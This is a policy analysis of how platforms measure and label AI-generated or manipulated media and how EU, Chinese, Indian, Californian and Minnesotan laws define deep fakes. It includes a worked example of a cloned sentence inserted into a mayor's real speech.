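A platform should decide what its label is for before it designs a labelling programme, as argued in *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, an earlier paper on the choice between process and harm labels. If the aim is only to tell people how something was made, the test is whether they understand the label. If the aim is to prevent deception, the platform has to show that people believe fewer false claims and don't stop believing true ones.

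The most useful figures would be error rates from a random sample. Suppose a platform takes 10,000 posts at random, and trained reviewers check each one against the written rule without knowing what the platform did with it. They decide that the rule covers 300 of the posts, of which the platform had labelled 100. It had also labelled 50 posts that the rule doesn't cover. Enforcement is therefore under-inclusive, because the platform missed two-thirds of the posts it should have labelled, and also over-inclusive, because a third of its labels are wrong.

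Several details of the sample matter:

- **When to draw it.** The platform should take the posts as people upload them and check later what happened to them. If it samples only posts that are still online, it leaves out everything it removed, rightly or wrongly.
- **How many to take.** With 300 covered posts, the estimate of one third would be accurate to within about five percentage points. If the rule covered only 1% of posts, the platform would need about 30,000 to find that many. It could instead take extra posts on wars and elections and adjust the totals for this.
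- **How to count views.** A missed fake with a million views does more damage than a thousand that nobody watched. The platform should publish the results both per post and per view.
- **What to do about doubt.** Reviewers will miss the best fakes and disagree about others. The platform should publish how often they disagreed and how many posts they couldn't classify.

Error rates don't show whether the platform acted in time. If Meta had labelled the fake video of Haifa after its first 700,000 views, it could have counted the label as a success, although most viewers would never have seen the label. A better measure is the share of a post's views that came before the label. For removals and demotions, platforms should also say which rule the post broke and how many decisions they reversed under each rule. Rijsbosch and colleagues want the EU database to include more standardised information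 on labelling. A separate field for labels that aren't penalties would fix the biggest gap.

Platforms are also best placed to test how labels affect viewers. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) explains that outside researchers can post, message or advertise on a live platform but have little control over who sees what. A platform could show different wordings of a label to randomly chosen users and then ask some of them a question about the post. For the mayor's clip, it could compare "altered" with "this recording has been slowed down" and ask viewers whether she was drunk. It would be hard to justify giving some voters no label on a dangerous fake, so the test should compare wordings. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* calls on companies to share more such data.

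Publishing error rates for each AI tool or editing technique could help deceivers learn which fakes get through, so companies have a fair reason to withhold them. Quarterly figures by broad subject and country would reveal much less, and regulators or vetted researchers could check the detailed rates in private.

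## How laws define the same content

Before regulators can check a platform's error rates, they have to decide which posts it should have labelled. The company's own definition no longer settles that, because the EU, China, India and many US states now define much the same content in law. These laws differ on whether AI has to be involved, and even more on who has to act.

### Two definitions in EU law

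The EU's AI Act defines a deep fake as an image, video or audio recording generated or manipulated with AI that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be ...". The Act's duties to mark AI output and label deep fakes have applied since 2 August 2026, although according to Rijsbosch and colleagues, tools already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

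The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, describes nearly the same content without mentioning AI. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. These platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as risks to elections and public security. The Act's suggested measures include putting "prominent markings" on generated or manipulated media that falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission confirms in its July guidelines on the AI Act that this wording covers media made with AI "or by any other tool".

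The broader definition comes with the weaker duty. A professional who publishes a deep fake must label it, whereas a large platform may choose other measures if they are reasonable, proportionate and effective. But platforms have less freedom in practice. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend clear labels that stay on the content when other users share it. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have also signed a code of conduct on disinformation, which commits them to policies, including proactive detection, against manipulative uses of generative AI.

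The AI Act doesn't cover the clip of the sober mayor's slowed speech. The Digital Services Act does, but it doesn't require a platform to label that particular clip.

The Digital Services Act also suggests giving "recipients of the service" an easy way to indicate that media is fake. Rijsbosch and colleagues take this to mean letting uploaders label their own posts, which all four platforms allow. Sekwenz reads it as including viewers who suspect a fake, so a label option for uploaders alone would not be enough. Sekwenz also warns that viewers may be bad at recognising AI content or may deliberately make false accusations, and that people may dismiss genuine political recordings as AI.

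### The four criteria for a deep fake

The Commission's guidelines divide the AI Act's definition into four criteria, and content has to meet all of them:

- **Resemblance.** The content must be highly similar to its subject, though not identical. Distinctive features count towards this.
- **Existing.** The subject must exist, or at least be something that could plausibly exist or have existed. An invented politician can qualify, but an elephant driving a car can't.
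- **Persons, objects, places, entities or events.** "Entities" means animals and other living things, so this covers almost anything a camera could record.
- **False appearance.** The content must wrongly seem authentic, meaning that it is what it purports to be, or truthful, meaning that what it shows is factually correct.

Under the second criterion, "existing" includes subjects that could plausibly exist. Before the guidelines came out, legal scholars disagreed about whether the Act covered only identifiable people and events. The Commission chose the broader reading because invented subjects can also deceive people. *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, a summary by the trade association European Outdoor Group, lists "plausibly existing subjects" among the ways the final text went beyond the draft. The broader reading is sensible policy,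 but the guidelines aren't binding, and a company that labelled only fakes of real people could still argue in court that "existing" excludes invented subjects.

The fourth criterion doesn't depend on the poster's intentions. The professional has to consider the message, the setting and the audience likely to see the content, but not every place where a stranger might repost it. A company that shows a deep fake only to its subscribers can judge it by how those subscribers would understand it.

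The criteria are easier to apply for someone who made the content than for someone who comes across it. When Rijsbosch and colleagues turned them into instructions for judging other people's posts, they had to revise the instructions several times, because the guidelines often gave no concrete help with the variety of content on social media.

### Private users and satire

The duty to label deep fakes does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission's examples include private individuals who make deep fakes and spread them on social media. A resident who clones the mayor's voice for fun can therefore post the result without a label, but a consultant working for the mayor's opponent must label it. Anyone who regularly earns money from an activity counts as a professional, so the duty probably applies to many YouTubers.

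Viewers can't tell whether a professional or a private citizen made a video, and it fools them equally well either way. The EU duty can also reach professionals outside the EU who post a deep fake on the open internet, so an American consultant could have a duty that a private citizen in Brussels doesn't.

Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that the exemption could cover a large share of social media users, so platforms' own labels are still essential. The tool's provider has to mark the file even if the user is exempt, but the mark is only useful if it survives the upload. When the researchers uploaded test files to the platforms and downloaded them again, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could read. The Commission "strongly encouraged" platforms to preserve marks and labels, but the AI Act doesn't require them to.

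The AI Act's lighter disclosure duty for satire also covers artistic, creative and fictional works if they "evidently" belong to one of those categories. The Commission considers the style, the setting and audience expectations, and excludes anything ambiguous. If a work is both creative and informative, the ordinary labelling duty applies.

An AI image that puts a real politician in a scene clearly meant to mock a policy qualifies as satire. A realistic picture of celebrities doing something they never did doesn't, unless it has a fictional, satirical or similar purpose. The audience must be able to recognise that purpose, which prevents people from calling a fake a joke only after they are caught. Satirists whose imitations are good enough to confuse viewers therefore face the stricter duty.

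### China: declared, possible and suspected AI

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. They cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes generated or synthesised with AI, whether or not the result is realistic, so they apply to an AI-generated image of a dragon as well as a fake image of a politician.

Companies that offer AI tools must put information about the content's origin in the file's metadata. If the tool could confuse the public, for example by cloning voices or swapping faces, they must normally also add a label that people can see or hear. Users who post AI content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

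Platforms must check each file's metadata and choose among three notices. If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it is. If only the uploader says so, the platform describes the content as possibly AI-generated. If neither does but the platform finds other traces of AI, it describes the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

This is more honest than a single label because viewers learn how strong the evidence is. But where fakes are rare, many "suspected" notices could be false alarms, which would damage trust in genuine footage.

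Meta, X and YouTube don't operate their social networks in mainland China, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, runs a separate app there. The law can still affect these platforms through files made with Chinese AI tools. In the upload test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, the files from Kling AI, a Chinese generator, contained machine-readable metadata, but the four platforms labelled only one of the seven Kling uploads, a video on TikTok. A national marking rule therefore does little for viewers in other countries unless foreign platforms read the marks.

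### India: the platform must check

An amendment to India's rules for online intermediaries took effect on 20 February 2026. It covers "synthetically generated information", which means audio or visual material created or altered with a computer so that it seems real and depicts a person or event in a way people are likely to take for the real thing. The definition does not require the use of AI, and it excludes routine or good-faith edits, such as colour correction and noise reduction, if they don't materially change or misrepresent the meaning.

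Social media companies with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label whatever they confirm as synthetic. Companies that offer tools for making such content must label it, embed lasting metadata, and take reasonable measures to block unlawful uses, including deceptive fakes of someone's voice or statements. After a court order or official notice, platforms have three hours to remove unlawful content, down from 36.

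India requires more of platforms than the EU does, because it doesn't let them rely on what uploaders tell them. But platforms have no dependable way to check, and the low labelling rates that Rijsbosch and colleagues found would look bad under a duty to verify. A company worried about losing its protection from liability for users' posts has good reason to label or remove doubtful ones, and the three-hour deadline leaves little time to find out whether a recording is genuine.

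### California: the file decides

California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. Since 2 August 2026, they have had to embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create or alter. They must also offer users an optional visible label and provide a free tool for checking whether content came from their systems.

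California amended the law in October 2025 to add duties for large online platforms from 1 January 2027. These platforms will have to check content for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, tell users when the data shows that content is AI-generated, substantially altered with AI or captured by a camera, and let users inspect the data. They must not knowingly strip this data if keeping it is technically feasible. Duties for makers of cameras and phones begin in 2028.

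A platform can follow these rules without deciding whether a video is misleading, satirical or important, so the law is easier to apply consistently than California's election laws, which a federal court struck down in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The ban on stripping provenance data also addresses the problem Rijsbosch and colleagues found when they downloaded their files. But if an uploaded file has no provenance data, the platform has nothing to disclose.

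### Minnesota: a crime instead of a label

Minnesota has a criminal law on election deepfakes. At least 22 US states had restricted them by April 2025, according to data from the advocacy group Public Citizen reported in The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025).

The Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* defines a deep fake as media "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it shows someone saying or doing something they did not. Its production must also have depended substantially on "technical means" rather than on a human impersonator. The statute doesn't mention AI, but the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024) describes deep fakes as media created with AI-powered tools. Someone relying on that description could wrongly conclude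 that the law doesn't cover fakes made with ordinary editing software.

Sharing a deep fake is a crime only if the person sharing it knows it is a deep fake, or recklessly ignores the possibility, and intends to hurt a candidate or influence an election. It is also a crime only if the person depicted did not consent. The ban applies in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and after absentee voting begins. A first offence normally carries up to 90 days in jail, and a candidate who commits one loses the nomination or office. The statute has no exemption for parody or for deep fakes that carry a particular label.

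X sued in April 2025, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment, was too vague, and conflicted with Section 230, the federal law a court later relied on to strike down California's AB 2655. Fortune quoted X's warning that the ban would "criminalize innocuous, election-related speech, including humor".

The court has not yet ruled on the free-speech question. That July it put X's constitutional claims on hold because a related case was already on appeal, but it let the Section 230 claim continue, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December Judge Laura Provinzino dismissed the Section 230 claim because X had not shown that it was likely to break the law. According to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, she found no evidence that X had shared deepfakes with the intent to hurt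 a candidate or influence an election, and X's lawyer had admitted this. X had said it largely leaves deepfakes to its users and Community Notes.

X has since amended its complaint. By September 2026, the state's attorney general had asked the court to dismiss the new version too, arguing that X still faced no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. Under that position, the law is less alarming for platforms but also gives them little reason to look for deepfakes, because a platform that doesn't know about a post can hardly intend to influence an election with it.

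Christopher Kohls, who made the parody advertisement of Kamala Harris, brought the related case with Mary Franson, a Minnesota state legislator. In February 2026, a federal appeals court refused to block the law while their case continued. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the court held Franson had waited too long by asking for an injunction 16 months after the law passed. The appeals court later declined to rehear the case.

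The lower court's reasoning about Kohls shows how unstable a "reasonable person" test can be. Judge Provinzino held that the Minnesota law didn't cover his videos, because he had labelled them as parody and they wouldn't deceive anyone. In California, Judge Mendez found that a similarly worded definition did cover the plaintiffs' parodies. Provinzino accepted that Franson could challenge the Minnesota law because she had reposted Elon Musk's copy of the Harris video, which had no parody label. *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a summary by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, describes these findings. In effect, a label can protect someone in Minnesota even though the statute doesn't mention labels, but only while it stays with the video.

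### One cloned sentence in a real speech

Suppose a consultant working for the mayor's opponent uses a popular AI voice tool to generate the sentence "The pool will close in the spring" in the mayor's voice, then inserts it into the genuine recording of her speech instead of slowing the recording down. The consultant posts the clip a week before the election without disclosing the use of AI.

The clip meets all four of the EU's criteria. The cloned voice closely resembles a real person, and the edited video seems to be an authentic recording of an event. The Commission's examples exclude a radio broadcast with sound cleaned up by AI, as long as the speakers' words and manner of speaking stay the same. This clip changes the words. It would arguably be a deep fake even if the mayor really planned to close the pool, because the recording would still be inauthentic.

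The table shows what each law would require if it applied to the town, the tool and the platform. The last column covers the slowed speech instead.

| Law | AI tool's provider | Consultant | Platform | Covers the slowed speech? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Machine-readable mark | Visible label | No duty | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | No duty | No duty | Expected to mark it, but may choose other measures | Probably |
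| China | Visible or audible label, plus metadata | Must declare it | Label, if metadata, a declaration or other traces point to AI | No |
| India | Should block it if unlawful; otherwise label and metadata | Must declare it | Check the declaration, then label | Probably |
| California | Hidden disclosure; must offer a visible label | No duty | From 2027, disclose any provenance data | No |
| Minnesota | No duty | No labelling duty, but sharing it is probably a crime | No labelling duty | Unclear |

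If a private resident had made the clip for fun, the EU would not require a visible label, but China and India would still require the resident to declare it. In Minnesota, the resident's intent would matter more than whether anyone had paid them. It is unclear whether Minnesota's law covers the slowed speech. The mayor did say every word, so a court would have to decide whether seeming drunk counts as "speech or conduct" she didn't engage in.

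Simple editing could also defeat some of these laws. The voice tool marks the few seconds of audio it produces, but an ordinary video editor may drop that metadata when the consultant combines the audio with the real speech. If it does, California's platform rule would require nothing. A Chinese platform would depend on finding other traces, and an Indian platform would still have to check the upload, which would contain no obvious evidence. The Digital Services Act's definition would still cover the clip, but somebody would have to notice one false sentence in several minutes of real speech.

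### Convergence and new mismatches

The laws are converging on requiring AI companies to put machine-readable marks or metadata in their files. The EU, China, India and California all require this, at least from larger providers. A platform that read these marks reliably and stopped removing them would be much closer to complying with several of these laws.

They also fit fairly well with the realism tests that Meta, YouTube and TikTok use. The EU reads "existing" broadly enough to cover the imaginary street that TikTok's users have had to label since 2023. In August, Rijsbosch and colleagues judged Instagram's disclosure rule the narrowest of the three because it left out images. Meta added photorealistic images to the rule on 2 December, the day the EU's four-month extension for existing AI tools ended. The timing may be a coincidence, since the deadline applied to tool providers, not social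 networks.

The laws differ on which techniques they cover. YouTube narrowed its disclosure rule to AI in 2026, which matches the AI Act but not the Digital Services Act or India's rules. If YouTube asks uploaders only about AI, they can answer honestly without disclosing that a speech was slowed down by ordinary editing. X still requires no disclosure outside its rule on war videos. None of the six laws covers miscaptioned media, the largest category in the Community Notes data.

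The case for one definition across countries is that videos cross borders within minutes. An uploader in Minneapolis can't be expected to know India's disclosure rules, and a platform with six definitions will train its moderators badly in most of them. If a clip is labeled in one country but not in another, viewers in the second may assume it is genuine. Regulators also can't compare companies' error rates if each country counts different posts as manipulated.

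Supporters of local definitions can point out that countries disagree about how much power the state should have over speech. If platforms applied the strictest law everywhere, the government that tolerated the least speech would set the rule for everyone. American courts might never allow a definition that works well in the EU. Some differences reflect local facts, such as when voting starts or which jokes people recognise. A bad definition also does less damage when other countries haven't copied it.

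The arguments for uniform rules are strongest for facts about the file, such as whether someone cloned a voice or slowed a recording. Platforms could record these facts and disclose them to viewers everywhere, while leaving removal and punishment to local law, since the arguments for local rules are strongest there. A government could use the same records to find posts it wanted to suppress, so they should describe only the alteration, without any finding about who was deceived or what the poster intended.
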